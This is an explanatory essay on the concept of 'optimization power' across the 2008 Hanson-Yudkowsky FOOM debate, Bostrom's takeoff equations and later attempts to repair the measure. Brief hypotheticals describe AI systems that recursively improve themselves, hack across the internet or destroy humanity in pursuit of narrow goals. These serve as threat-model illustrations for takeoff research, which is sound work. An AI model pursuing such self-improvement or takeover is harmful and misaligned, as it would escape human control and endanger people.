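# Criticism of "optimization power" from the 2008 FOOM debate to the takeoff skeptics

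## The two meanings of "optimization power"

"Optimization power" has two meanings in the debate over whether AI far more capable than people could arrive suddenly. Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced the first in 2008. It measures, in bits, how improbable a result would have been if nothing had been steering toward it. The second comes from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on superintelligence, where optimization power is the effort that goes into making an AI system more intelligent. It is one term in his equation for how fast the system improves. Critics objected to both uses as soon as they appeared.

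Yudkowsky is an AI theorist and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. In late 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson debated on the blog Overcoming Bias, mainly about "FOOM", a very fast takeoff within a single AI project as the AI improves itself. ("Takeoff" is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability.) Yudkowsky thought FOOM likely. Hanson found it implausible that one project could outgrow the rest of the world so quickly. They debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, according to the chronology on LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's blogging. MIRI collected the exchange in a 2013 book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published his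 own account of takeoff the following year. Yudkowsky had set out the bits measure in blog posts of September and October 2008, some weeks before the main exchange with Hanson.

### Optimization power in bits

The first of these posts, Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008), starts with a Toyota Corolla, which contains about 10^29 atoms. Almost none of the other ways to arrange those atoms would make a car, and most of the vehicles they could make would be worse, such as a Corolla with a scrambled air conditioner. A few would be faster or safer, so the Corolla is not optimal. It is still optimized, in the sense that its designers had to hit a tiny target in an enormous space of possible arrangements. Yudkowsky proposed measuring how small that target is relative to the space.

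The calculation starts with a preference ordering and a baseline. The preference ordering ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best by the optimizer's standards. The baseline gives the probability each outcome is assumed to have when no optimizer acts.

1. Rank the possible outcomes by the preference ordering.
2. Give each outcome its baseline probability. If the outcomes are finite in number and equally likely, this is just a matter of counting them.
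3. Take the outcome that actually occurred, and add up the probabilities of that outcome and of every other outcome ranked equal to it or higher.
4. Divide 1 by this total, and take the logarithm to base 2.

As a formula, for an achieved outcome x:

optimization power = log₂ (1 / P(an outcome at least as good as x))

Suppose a puzzle has eight possible states, ranked without ties, and shaking it at random is equally likely to produce any of them. If a solver gets it into the best state, only one state in eight is that good, so the total in step 3 is 1/8. Its reciprocal is 8, and the base-2 logarithm of 8 is 3, so the solver has exerted 3 bits. If the solver reaches only the second-best state, two states are at least that good, the total is 2/8, and the score is 2 bits. The third-best state scores about 1.4 bits and the fourth-best exactly 1. The worst state scores 0 because all eight states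 are at least as good as it is.

Each additional bit halves the target's share of the possibilities, so twenty bits correspond to a target of about one in a million. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) uses a logarithm because the raw improbabilities quickly become unmanageable. Its example is shuffling the letters of a book until they form a play as good as Shakespeare's, which would take far more than a trillion attempts.

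The baseline matters as much as the ranking. If the eight-state puzzle has a loose spring that makes it fall into its best state half the time on its own, a solver who puts it there scores 1 bit instead of 3. The lower score is intended, because Yudkowsky described the figure as how surprising an outcome would be if one assumed there was no optimizer. He concluded that a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence that there was one.

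The idea also has a link to physics, where entropy measures disorder. Yudkowsky imagined a switch, in an unknown position, that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Forcing it to the "saved" position removes one bit of uncertainty from the switch, and the second law of thermodynamics requires that bit to go somewhere else, such as into a photon of waste heat that nobody cares about. Disorder can therefore fall with respect to a preference ordering even though total physical entropy does not, as long as the preferences concern only some parts of the world.

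If an optimizer does not state its preference ordering, an observer has to infer it, and could invent one to fit any outcome. After thirty coin flips, for example, one could say that a hidden mind wanted exactly the string that came up. Yudkowsky's answer was that attributing a goal to a system is worthwhile only if describing the goal and the system's power shortens the total description of what one observes. A goal made up after the event fails this test because describing it takes as many words as describing the event itself. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) makes the same point using a prior over possible goals, in which the hypothesis that a lottery "wanted" a specific row of six numbers to win on a specific date starts with a very low probability, and simpler desires start with higher ones.

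Attributing goals to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, helps predict how its games will end. An opponent cannot foresee the machine's moves or the exact final position, but can predict with some confidence that Deep Blue will win. Attributing goals does not help predict where the balls will come to rest after a billiard shot, which normally requires working out every collision.

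### Power and intelligence

Yudkowsky distinguished optimization power from intelligence. A process can hit a small target just by using enormous resources, and his usual example was natural selection. It produced butterflies, which human engineers cannot yet build, but it needed a global ecosystem of millions of species and a vast stretch of time. Human engineers get results with far less of both. Yudkowsky therefore suggested measuring intelligence as optimization power divided by the resources used. He also suggested an alternative, which was to ask how much prior optimization had gone into the system that produced the result. Deep Blue shows why this second measure might be useful. Its programmers did the work of winning at chess once, when they wrote the program, but the program has to search afresh in every game.

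Under the definition above, memory, processing power and sensory bandwidth are resources a system uses, and a system that achieves the same result with less of them is more intelligent. Some people expect such resources to count toward intelligence instead. Yudkowsky recalled a senior AI researcher who proposed to rate a system's intelligence by all three.

Yudkowsky did not define intelligence by efficiency alone either. *Measuring Optimization Power* ends by defining it as "efficient cross-domain optimization". His post the next day, *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (28 October 2008), took up the distinction between the two quantities. "Cross-domain" excludes systems like Deep Blue, which steer very well inside one narrow field and not at all outside it. It also allows for solutions that go outside the assumed rules of a task. Plucking the opponent's queen off the board is illegal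 in chess, but Yudkowsky considered such shortcuts creative outside the game and wanted a definition of intelligence that gave credit for them.

For arguments about danger, though, he thought power was what mattered. An AI that can hack its way across the internet, build molecular machinery and wipe out humanity is dangerous even if someone judges it "not really intelligent". An AI with very little ability to steer the future could neither harm nor benefit humanity much.

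Yudkowsky acknowledged that the measure is mostly an ideal. Outside small, formal domains, nobody can list all the outcomes, rank them and assign each a baseline probability. "You can't actually measure optimization power on any real-world problem," he wrote in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*. He compared it to exact Bayesian updating over all hypotheses, which is also impossible in practice but which people still use as the standard that practical methods try to approximate.

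### Optimization power as effort

Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, needed the phrase for a different job. His question was how long a takeoff would last once it began. He distinguished slow takeoffs, over decades or centuries, from moderate ones, over months or years, and fast ones, over minutes, hours or days, and he thought the slow kind improbable. To organise the argument he wrote the speed of improvement as a fraction:

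dI/dt = O/R

Here, I is the system's intelligence and t is time, so dI/dt is the rate at which intelligence rises. O is optimization power, which Bostrom glossed as "quality-weighted design effort", meaning the work that goes into making the system more intelligent, with skilled work counting for more. R is recalcitrance, Bostrom's term for the inverse of the system's responsiveness to that work, so it is high when a given effort yields little gain in intelligence. Bostrom called the expression "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to quantify the three terms.

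Both O and R can change. Bostrom compared changes in recalcitrance to the progress of a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges go quickly, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are easy because few places remain. For an AI near human level, he considered how hard it would be to improve its algorithms, knowledge, and hardware. He found this hard to judge for algorithms, but knowledge and hardware seemed easier to improve. A system that read with a ten-year-old's understanding but at machine speed could absorb the Library of Congress within weeks, and a project with money could rent or buy more computers.

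Effort, meanwhile, has three sources:

O = O_system + O_project + O_world

These are the contributions of the AI itself, of the team that builds it, and of everyone else whose work the team can use, such as chip manufacturers and university computer scientists. At first the AI's share is negligible. Bostrom expected the outside shares to grow as the project began to look promising and attracted money and staff. He called the point at which the AI's share might exceed the other two combined the "crossover".

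The crossover condition is hard to meet. *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a guide for an online reading group on the book, gives the example of Google making its search engine 10% faster to use. Google's own employees benefit too, but if they spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company saves only 0.05% of its work time, and its next improvement arrives barely sooner. The feedback is strong only if a project's output makes up most of what goes into its further work.

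Beyond the crossover, the growth in I feeds O, and O in turn feeds the growth in I. How fast the result climbs depends on R. The simplest case is the one that Bostrom worked first. Let recalcitrance be a constant, k, and let all the effort come from the AI, which devotes its whole intelligence to improving itself, so that O = I. (He credited Yudkowsky with a similar example from 2008.) Then

dI/dt = I/k

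The rate of growth is now proportional to the amount already there, as with money at compound interest. The solution is

I = A e^(t/k)

where A is the intelligence at the start. This is exponential growth, with a doubling time of about 0.69k. If k were 10 months, intelligence would double roughly every 7 months for as long as the assumptions held. Had the effort stayed constant instead, the same recalcitrance would have given a straight line, with the same gain every month. The explosive shape comes entirely from the feedback.

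Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, wrote the effort as αI + β, where αI is the AI's own contribution and β is a fixed contribution from outside researchers. With constant recalcitrance, I still grows exponentially even though the AI is not working alone, and the outside contribution matters less as I increases.

Bostrom's second illustration is steeper. Suppose that before the crossover the outside effort is a constant, c, and that the system's capability nevertheless doubles every 18 months. Constant effort yields accelerating gains only if recalcitrance is falling, and the arithmetic works out if R = 1/I. Now keep that pattern going and add the AI's own effort:

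dI/dt = (c + I) I

At the crossover the two contributions are equal, so the total effort is double what it was. The next doubling of capability takes 7.5 months instead of 18. Within 17.9 months capability has grown a thousandfold, and at 18 months the solution goes to infinity. Bostrom presented both cases as illustrations and did not take the infinity literally, since physical limits would intervene first. He claimed that the feedback after the crossover tends strongly to make a takeoff faster.

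### A result and an input

Bostrom's O is the effort someone puts into a task, whereas Yudkowsky's bits score the outcome after the fact. In the eight-state puzzle, a solver who works for a week and leaves the puzzle in its worst state has put in a lot of effort but exerted 0 bits. A solver who finds the best state on a lucky first try gets the full 3 bits with almost no effort.

The two meanings also treat difficulty differently. Yudkowsky's measure includes it, because a harder target, in the sense of a less probable one, raises the number of bits. Bostrom kept difficulty out of O and gave it a separate term, R, so a team working the same hours exerts the same optimization power on an easy problem as on a hard one.

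Yudkowsky had made this distinction in 2008. When a reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* suggested that finding the highest of many peaks should count for more than climbing a single hill, he replied that this was a question about how much effort something takes, which he was not trying to measure. The two are still easy to confuse, and a later commenter admitted to having been sloppy about "power vs effort for years". Bostrom's term is closer to the resources by which Yudkowsky divided optimization power to get intelligence. The match is loose, because Bostrom weighted effort by its quality and so counted some of the worker's skill as input.

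## Objections to the bits measure, from 2008 to the later repairs

Readers raised most of the serious objections to the bits measure in 2008, in the comments under Yudkowsky's posts. Some objections concerned the preference ordering and the baseline, which a person must supply before calculating anything. Others concerned the result, which can be enormous for a trivial task. Several people have since tried to repair the measure, but most of these repairs fix one problem by making the measure more vulnerable to another.

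### Preferences and baselines

In the first comment under *Optimization*, Hanson observed that one can explain any behavior as the optimization of some preferences unless one starts with a narrow prior over possible preferences. In the eight-state puzzle, for example, a solver who leaves the puzzle in its best state scores 3 bits. If the ordering is reversed, that state becomes the worst of the eight, and the same solver scores 0 for the same behavior. An observer who may pick the ordering afterwards can therefore give any final state the full 3 bits.

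Hanson added that this doesn't seem to be much of a problem in practice, which he found interesting. Yudkowsky replied with his description-length test, which requires a belief about a system's goal to make some outcomes more surprising than others before they happen. He said real cases tend to pass because most things worth describing as optimizers keep the same preferences for longer than it takes to observe them repeatedly, and because things of one kind, such as humans, often want similar things. A commenter with the username Caledonian objected that people base their idea of what an intelligent being would want on their own preferences, so anyone who applies it to aliens or AIs has to justify it separately.

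A commenter on a later LessWrong post, *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, gave the extreme version of Hanson's worry, that one can describe a person as optimizing very hard for exactly what they do, whatever it is. The commenter proposed allowing only goals that are simple in some background language. This rules out goals that merely restate the behavior, but somebody still has to choose the language. Simplicity also doesn't show whether a system is pursuing an ordering or its reverse, because the reverse takes barely one more word to state. One can tell which only by watching the system over many trials, so Yudkowsky's reply is much stronger for a chess program that plays every day than for a single unexplained outcome.

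The baseline can change the score just as much, as with the loose spring that cut the solver's 3 bits to 1. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* gave a more awkward example, an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads the next time someone flips it. The coin would probably have come up tails about half the time anyway, so the AI can never score more than about 1 bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a Dyson sphere (a shell of energy collectors around a star) to power an endless search for evidence that the coin survived.

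The correct score under the definition is 1 bit, because the AI's goal concerns only the coin. But Yudkowsky had argued that an AI's danger depends on its power. If bits are meant to measure that kind of power, the coin AI is a counterexample, because the score leaves out any effects on the world that the optimizer has no preferences about.

### Small targets that are easy to hit

Shane Legg, a machine-intelligence researcher who later co-founded DeepMind, thought the relative size of the target was not enough to measure optimization power. A tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space is smooth and slopes toward the optimum. A bigger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure or its structure leads the search away from the target.

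Phil Goetz gave the example of finding the point closest to zero. Suppose each coordinate is a whole number from −500 to 500. The answer is all zeros however many coordinates there are, but its score grows with their number. With one coordinate, the answer is one of 1,001 possibilities and scores about 10 bits. With ten it scores about 100 bits, and with a million, about 10 million.

In October a commenter whom Yudkowsky addressed as Toby set two tasks side by side. Both ask for a string of 10 million binary digits. In the easy one, no two neighboring digits may differ. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, out of 2^10,000,000, so a success scores

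log₂ (2^10,000,000 / 2) = 9,999,999 bits

In the other task, the string has to sound like a nice song when played as an MP3 file. Far more strings do that, so a success scores fewer bits, even though composing a song takes more work than printing identical digits, which needs only a few lines of code.

Yudkowsky answered Legg by distinguishing between the difficulty of a problem, meaning the mental effort it seems to need, the optimization power exerted in solving it, and the intelligence used. Difficulty depends on who is searching. The identical-digits task looks easy, he told Toby, because a person thinks of the short program at once and doesn't notice having done any work. A mind that could only submit random strings to a black-box tester would find it harder than the song, and another mind might find singing MP3s natural. Programmers had recently built a provably correct checkers player,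 which Yudkowsky considered the most powerful possible optimizer for checkers from the standard starting position. He argued that if a mechanical solution meant no optimization was happening, perfect checkers would require no optimization power.

Legg was unmoved, and said that the only way to deny his point was to be a strong believer in the "no free lunch" theorem. Wolpert and Macready proved several such theorems in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997), showing that an algorithm that does unusually well on one class of problems must do correspondingly badly on another. If every possible problem were equally likely, no search would beat blind guessing on average, and only the size of the target would matter. But real problems have structure, and good searchers exploit it. Legg also objected that Yudkowsky had described the measure as a way "to quantify the power of a mind".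 By that description, a mind with a very high score should be powerful, but a very simple algorithm on modest hardware can get a massive score. Yudkowsky did not answer this objection in the thread.

Yudkowsky was right that the bits describe an outcome, and that difficulty is not a property of outcomes. If two solvers face the same puzzle, with the same ordering and baseline, the one with more bits got the better result, whatever method it used. Legg was also right that this comparison doesn't work across different puzzles. If one system scores 10 million bits for producing identical digits and another scores a hundred bits for engineering, we can't tell from these scores which system is cleverer or which one to worry about.

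*How to measure optimisation power* (2012), a LessWrong post, asked whether anyone had a fully defined and agreed measure, and nobody produced one. One commenter compared a program that does subtraction with a program that finds true-or-false values to satisfy a logical formula, a task for which nobody knows an efficient general method. The two tasks can be set up so that a random guess is equally likely to succeed at either. Both programs then get the same score in bits, even though a pocket calculator can do the first task and a program that did the second efficiently would transform computer science.

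Tim Tyler raised a related objection in 2008, that the measure ignores time and the number of attempts. This usually makes exhaustive search, which tries every option, the best algorithm. A 2012 discussion more or less settled the matter by giving the score to a particular system, including its hardware and deadline, and not to an algorithm in the abstract. An AI that someone will destroy within a year therefore gets nothing from a search that takes a century.

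Putting time into the measure more directly doesn't help. When MinibearRex (2012) reposted Yudkowsky's October article for discussion, Richard Kennaway asked whether the measure should be a rate, in bits per second. He then objected that the score would rise in proportion to clock speed, even though speeding up a desk calculator a billionfold wouldn't make it intelligent.

### Wealth and evidence

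In a one-sentence comment in October 2008, Hanson said it was not yet clear to him what distinguished "this" from wealth and power, which also let people achieve goals that looked unlikely beforehand. Yudkowsky replied that he did not equate intelligence with raw bits in an arbitrary domain, and that he would deal with the question in the next day's post. That post, of 28 October, defined intelligence in a way that counts money as a cost. In principle, this answered Hanson's objection by dividing optimization power by the resources used. But it gave him no way to do the division, because Yudkowsky had already conceded, in the post Hanson was commenting on, that nobody can calculate exact optimization power for most real problems.

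What counts as a resource is also unclear. One commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account, and so has more optimization power than Einstein. Yudkowsky could accept this, since the claim is about power. To rank the two men's intelligence correctly, though, he would have to count the money or the password among the idiot's resources, and it is hard to see why he should not then count Einstein's knowledge of physics too. Another reader described two identical computers buried on the moon, only one of which had enough energy nearby to dig itself out. He asked how much of the universe one has to include in an optimizer before its power has a single value.

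Yudkowsky also claimed that a highly optimized outcome is strong evidence of an optimizer. One commenter objected that this repeats the fallacy behind p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed, if only chance is at work. Bayesian updating instead uses the probability of the exact result without an optimizer, divided by its probability with one. Suppose we know in advance that any optimizer would exert at least 100 bits. An outcome of 10 bits is then evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce an outcome at least that good only once in 1,024 tries.

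The same thing can happen in the eight-state puzzle. Suppose any solver would certainly reach one of the top two states, and the puzzle is found in the third-best. That outcome scores 1.4 bits, even though it proves that no solver was there.

This objection is correct, but it applies to the claim about evidence, not to the score. The commenter allowed that the inference works if an optimizer is equally likely to exert any number of bits, which is a further assumption about optimizers. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) also criticized Yudkowsky's definition, describing it as ordinary Bayesian inference applied to a vague phenomenon and of no help in identifying the pace of AI development.

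### Repairs

Legg had already developed a rival measure with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It scores an agent by its average performance across environments that random programs generate, so a system that can only print zeros no longer gets a high score. But nobody can compute the measure exactly, and it needs a prior over environments. Hibbard (2008) showed that it is biased unless one restricts the choice of universal Turing machine, the idealized computer that runs the programs. The measure therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of computer, much as the bits measure depends on an arbitrary baseline.

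Others kept the bits measure but tried to remove the effect of luck. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* noticed that a solver that always reaches the best of eight states scores 3 bits in one run and 6 in two, because two runs have 64 possible results between them, even though the solver is no stronger. Dividing by the number of runs fixes this, but a solver that sometimes makes mistakes may still score low through bad luck. One that reaches the second-best state twice and the best state once averages 7/3 bits, though its usual performance could be better. The commenter therefore proposed averaging the bits over all the results a solver might produce, weighted by their probabilities. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) defines the power of an action in the same way. A solver with equal chances of reaching the best and second-best states has (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5 bits.

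Averaging credits even someone who does nothing useful with optimization power. Shaking the puzzle at random leaves it in each of its eight states one time in eight, and the average score of those states is about 1.1 bits.

A preference ordering also does not rank gambles. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) compares two agents. One reaches the best state half the time and the third-best half the time. The other reaches the second-best state 99% of the time and the fourth-best 1% of the time. The ordering alone does not determine which did better. Average bits do rank the agents, but the ranking depends on the baseline. In the eight-state puzzle, the first agent averages 2.2 bits and the second 2.0. If shaking left the puzzle in its third-best state half the time, while the top two states kept their one-in-eight chances, the first agent would average 1.7 bits and the second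 still 2.0.

The post adds that someone also has to choose when to look, since ranks in an ordering can't be averaged over time. Once numbers replace ranks, the problem becomes one of maximizing reward, and the post doubts that it is then much use to think of optimization as movement up an ordering. The researcher Alex Altair disagreed in a comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, arguing that optimization is just a system's state going up an ordering and that only agents need numbers, because they have to choose between gambles.

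The usual way to supply numbers is a utility function, which records how much better one outcome is than another. This would meet a further complaint from *How to measure optimisation power*, that an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find but only a tiny bit better than the human one is nothing to fear. (A commenter replied that some problems just are like this. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 out of 1, a single bit gets you there and another hundred hardly matter.)

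But utility functions have no natural zero or unit. Adding 100 to every utility, or doubling them all, leaves the preferences unchanged, so neither should affect the score. Altair's 2012 attempt used the rate at which expected utility changes, relative to its size. It failed this test because a rise from 1 to 2 is a doubling, but after adding 100 to every utility, the same rise is only about 1%. A later scheme, based on work by the alignment researcher John Wentworth, also fails. Its bits are units of utility, so multiplying every utility by ten multiplies the optimization power by ten.

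*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tried measuring each utility from the worst outcome. This version takes the baseline's expected utility above that minimum, finds the share that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, and scores the outcome as the logarithm of one over that share. If the eight states have utilities from 0 to 7, the best one scores 2 bits. The post rejects this version because a made-up outcome with zero probability and hugely negative utility could push the score arbitrarily low. The formula does not quite do this, since adding an impossible ninth state with a utility of −993 raises the best state's score to almost 3 bits, Yudkowsky's original figure. The post still had good reason to reject it, because an impossible outcome should not change the score.

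A follow-up in August 2023 started instead from a list of what a good measure should do. It assumes a finite set of outcomes, a baseline, a utility function, and an action that gives each outcome a new probability.

1. The score varies continuously with the baseline, the new probabilities and the utilities.
2. Multiplying all utilities by a positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding a constant to all utilities leaves it unchanged.
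4. An action that leaves expected utility at its baseline level scores 0.
5. An action with higher expected utility scores higher.
6. A random mixture of two actions scores the weighted average of their scores.

Provided that at least two outcomes differ in utility, a measure meets all six conditions if and only if it has the form

optimization power = expected value of v under the action

Here v is the original utility function, rescaled by a positive factor and shifted so that its expected value under the baseline is 0. The expected value of v is therefore just expected utility in other units. The rescaling may depend on the baseline and the preferences, as long as it does so continuously. If utilities run from 0 to 7, for example, and the gap between worst and best is rescaled to 1, the best state scores 0.5.

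People often want such a measure to reveal something that expected utility doesn't. The follow-up made this an informal seventh condition, "interesting and not weird", and presented the result as an impossibility. Strictly, the theorem does not show that the seven conditions conflict, because nobody has defined the seventh. The follow-up treats the theorem as moderately strong evidence that they do, but leaves open the possibility that some subtler rescaling could be interesting.

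Yudkowsky's measure, averaged over outcomes, violates the first, fourth and fifth conditions. It violates the fourth by giving the random shaking 1.1 bits. It violates the fifth when, for example, three equally likely outcomes are worth 0, 3 and 4. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits, while a coin toss between the best and the worst has an expected utility of 2 but scores 0.79 bits.

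The mathematician Scott Garrabrant suggested giving up the sixth condition instead. His measure starts from disturbance, which is how far an action moves the probabilities from the baseline, regardless of anyone's preferences. An action's optimization power is the smallest disturbance that would achieve an expected utility at least as high, so extra disturbance adds nothing to the score. An action that makes things worse gets a negative score, equal in size to the smallest disturbance that would undo the loss. This measure meets the other five conditions, but one can no longer assign bits to a single outcome and then average them. It also needs a formula for disturbance, and the one in the proposal, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the baseline to the new probabilities, gives an infinite score to a solver who is certain to reach the best of the eight states.

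Every repair that compares an action with what would have happened anyway still needs a baseline, and commenters on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* disagreed about whether that is a defect. One objected that a person who knew everything about a system would find nothing it did surprising, so with enough knowledge nothing would count as an optimizer. The reply gave the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits for tidying it. Those bits come from comparing the room with and without the robot, so learning how the robot works doesn't change them. An experimenter could measure them by setting up the same mess in two rooms and putting the robot in only one.

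Another commenter thought that finding the right baseline was "the entire problem". A taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, and a baseline that reflects this already contains most of what one hoped to learn about difficulty. The two-room experiment avoids this problem because someone can run it. Nobody can rerun the history of life without natural selection, so natural selection's score in bits depends on a guess.

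## Hanson's objections to the concept as a forecasting tool, and Vinding's later version

In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky used optimization power to explain why history had sped up and why AI would speed it up again, which did not require exact scores. Hanson objected that nobody had tested the underlying theory, so forecasts that relied on it deserved little confidence.

### Meta-level determinism

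In June 2008 Yudkowsky described the history of Earth as a history of optimizers. Most of the time they turn out products at an accelerating rate, because one invention opens the way to others. Occasionally an innovation changes the optimization process itself, and everything after it goes faster, as sex did for natural selection and science did for human thought. Such changes are rare because an optimizer's products normally can't alter the optimizer. Genes don't redesign natural selection, and writing and science have only a shallow effect on the brain. Yudkowsky called this a protected meta-level, and an AI that rewrote its own code would break the protection. He argued that progress over time would then look nothing like Earth's history so far, even if the same optimization power still produced the same improvement.

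Hanson replied that month in *Eliezer’s Meta-Level Determinism* (2008). He read the claim as a ranking of innovations by how much they speed up growth:

1. A new dominant optimization process, such as natural selection, brains with culture, or full AI.
2. A change to how such a process works, such as cells and sex in biology, or writing and science in human history.
3. An ordinary innovation that opens the way to others.

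Yudkowsky had offered no theoretical argument for the ranking, but Hanson thought its predictions about the past could be checked. He listed five dramatic events in the fossil record: the first cells (3.8 billion years ago), threads of simple cells (3.5), single-celled organisms with a nucleus (1.8), organisms that may have reproduced sexually (1.1) and animals (0.6). By his count, perhaps two of the five belonged at the second level and none at the first. He added that the beginning of human culture wasn't remotely as noticeable as these events. He conceded that the fossil record was too poor to expect a close match, and claimed only that the evidence did not strongly support the ranking.

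Commenters thought Hanson had overlooked the obvious. One pointed out that no pottery or large hadron colliders appear before human culture, and another that North America's large mammals disappeared at roughly the time people arrived. The early end of Hanson's count is also debatable, because the first cells, the oldest sign of life on his list, could equally well mark the start of natural selection, which belongs at the first level.

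Evidence from more recent history fits Yudkowsky's view less well. The arrivals of humans, farming and industry seem to have raised growth rates by similar amounts, but as Hanson read Yudkowsky's view, the arrival of humans should have raised them by far the most. Hanson placed the start of writing at roughly the same time as farming, but doubted that writing caused farming, because few people could write and what they wrote did little for farmers. Writing actually came thousands of years after farming, which strengthens his point. He thought it more plausible that people had slowly learned enough about plants and animals to live in one place. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting industry. He guessed that the key to industry was networks of specialists, which needed a large and dense economy first.

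Hanson accepted that changes to the process itself are probably stronger, all else being equal. But if this tendency is weak, an AI that can rewrite itself may not be so special, because being able to change itself doesn't mean it knows which changes would be useful.

Hanson, like Yudkowsky, expected extraordinary growth. In another post of June 2008, which Yudkowsky (2013) quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Hanson treated animal brains, humans, farming and industry as four jumps to faster growth and extrapolated to a fifth. This transition would take a few years at most, after which the economy would double every week to month. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about which evidence to trust and whether one project could keep the gains to itself.

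### Vetted abstractions

By December Hanson had extended the objection from this one theory to new concepts in general. He argued that people can invent abstractions far too easily, so they should first try them on familiar things, where mistakes show up, a rule he called "test near, apply far". His own concepts came from the study of economic growth, where hundreds of researchers had spent decades checking them against data and against each other, while Yudkowsky's had no such record. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's reply, *Whence Your Abstractions?* (2008), added that if Hanson's "singularity" was a very broad category, so was "optimization process".

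Yudkowsky answered that past data can fit many abstractions equally well. His example was a well-known model from growth theory in which people produce new ideas by combining old ones. A hundred ideas taken three at a time give 161,700 combinations, far more than anyone can explore. But the model's conclusions depend only on there being more ideas than people to explore them, so any other theory with that feature fits the same history. Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power, is ambiguous in the same way, since it could describe progress per year, per dollar of investment, or per unit of optimization pressure from the engineers. All three readings fit the past data but lead to different predictions about what happens when the engineers become faster.

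He also asked Hanson how anyone could have predicted the effects of human intelligence using only abstractions tested before humans existed. Hanson admitted that some observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job. This is a weakness of his rule, which works worst for unprecedented events.

Yudkowsky then asked how many new assumptions a model could have before it stopped being vetted. Hanson replied that there was no clear line, since vetting was a matter of degree, and that he wanted people's confidence to reflect that degree. Yudkowsky's argument does not refute this milder version of Hanson's objection. If even a well-tested model leaves several possibilities open, an untested one leaves at least as many, and Yudkowsky conceded that no simple rule would rank his own abstractions first. He also claimed that natural selection had met no diminishing returns on brain size,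 because a human brain is only four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Hanson answered that the size comparison fell far short of showing this.

### Researchers who run on their own computers

Yudkowsky asked Hanson whether Moore's law would have kept the same pace if the computers of 1970 had been able to run a researcher as capable as a human, at human speed. If the first doubling of computer speed takes 18 months and the researchers then move to the new machines, the next doubling takes 9 months, the one after that 4.5, and so on, so infinitely many doublings take 36 months in total.

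The continuous version uses y for the amount of thinking time the researchers have had, and assumes that computer speed grows exponentially with it, as e^y. Human researchers think at a constant rate, so y keeps pace with the calendar and the result is the ordinary Moore's law. Researchers who run on the latest computers accumulate thinking time at the speed of those computers:

dy/dt = e^y

The solution is

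y = −ln(c − t)

where c depends on the starting point. Computer speed is then 1/(c − t), which becomes infinite when t reaches c. With an initial doubling time of 18 months this takes about 26 months, less than the 36 above because the researchers speed up continuously instead of waiting for each doubling.

Yudkowsky took the infinity to mean only that progress should be much faster than before, and he expected better algorithms to matter more than speed. The equation also leaves out time spent waiting for factories and experiments, which don't speed up just because the researchers do.

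Hanson pointed to his 1998 paper, *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, as a crude early attempt at the kind of model he wanted. It uses standard growth theory to predict that an economy in which computers can do human work would double within months. Yudkowsky objected that it contained no minds faster than human ones, and that his own equation made fewer new assumptions. Hanson defended treating labor as a single quantity that combines the number of workers with their speed and training, though he agreed that a model could reasonably treat speed differently in research. He also told another commenter that he had never said productivity couldn't "go through the roof" in a model with well-vetted abstractions.

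### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* is the fullest reply to Hanson's criticism. In it, Yudkowsky restated his definition of optimization power but suggested that it might not suit this subject. He wrote that the narrowness of the target a search hits "does not correspond very directly to most historical observables". He proposed studying returns on cognitive reinvestment instead, meaning how much thinking ability a system gains by using its present ability to create larger brains, faster brains or better designs.

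Yudkowsky compared an AI's self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor, built by Enrico Fermi. The reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produced. A reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output took two minutes to double because some of the neutrons were released late. If the prompt neutrons alone had produced the same k, output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Self-improvement could likewise fizzle, grow steadily like the world economy, or explode, depending on how large the returns are and how soon the AI can reinvest them.

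The case for a fizzle is that each further gain may require exponentially more work. If the return on work equals its base-10 logarithm, a million units of work return 6 units. Adding those 6 units to the million raises the return by less than three millionths of a unit.

Yudkowsky thought human evolution counted against this. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from ape-like ancestors to *Homo erectus*. Brains also grew as their algorithms improved, although a better algorithm could have let a smaller brain do the same work with less energy. So additional thinking must have been worth the energy it used. He argued that if steady outside pressure could produce such gains, a mind that applied its own growing optimization power to the same task should either get stuck early or take off.

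This evidence counts against the most pessimistic curves but is much weaker evidence of how steep the real one is. Yudkowsky admitted that the fourfold difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains is little evidence of the returns to size, because most of the difference in ability probably comes from better algorithms. He was also unsure how capable an AI had to be before a takeoff could start, and did not think anyone could predict when it would happen.

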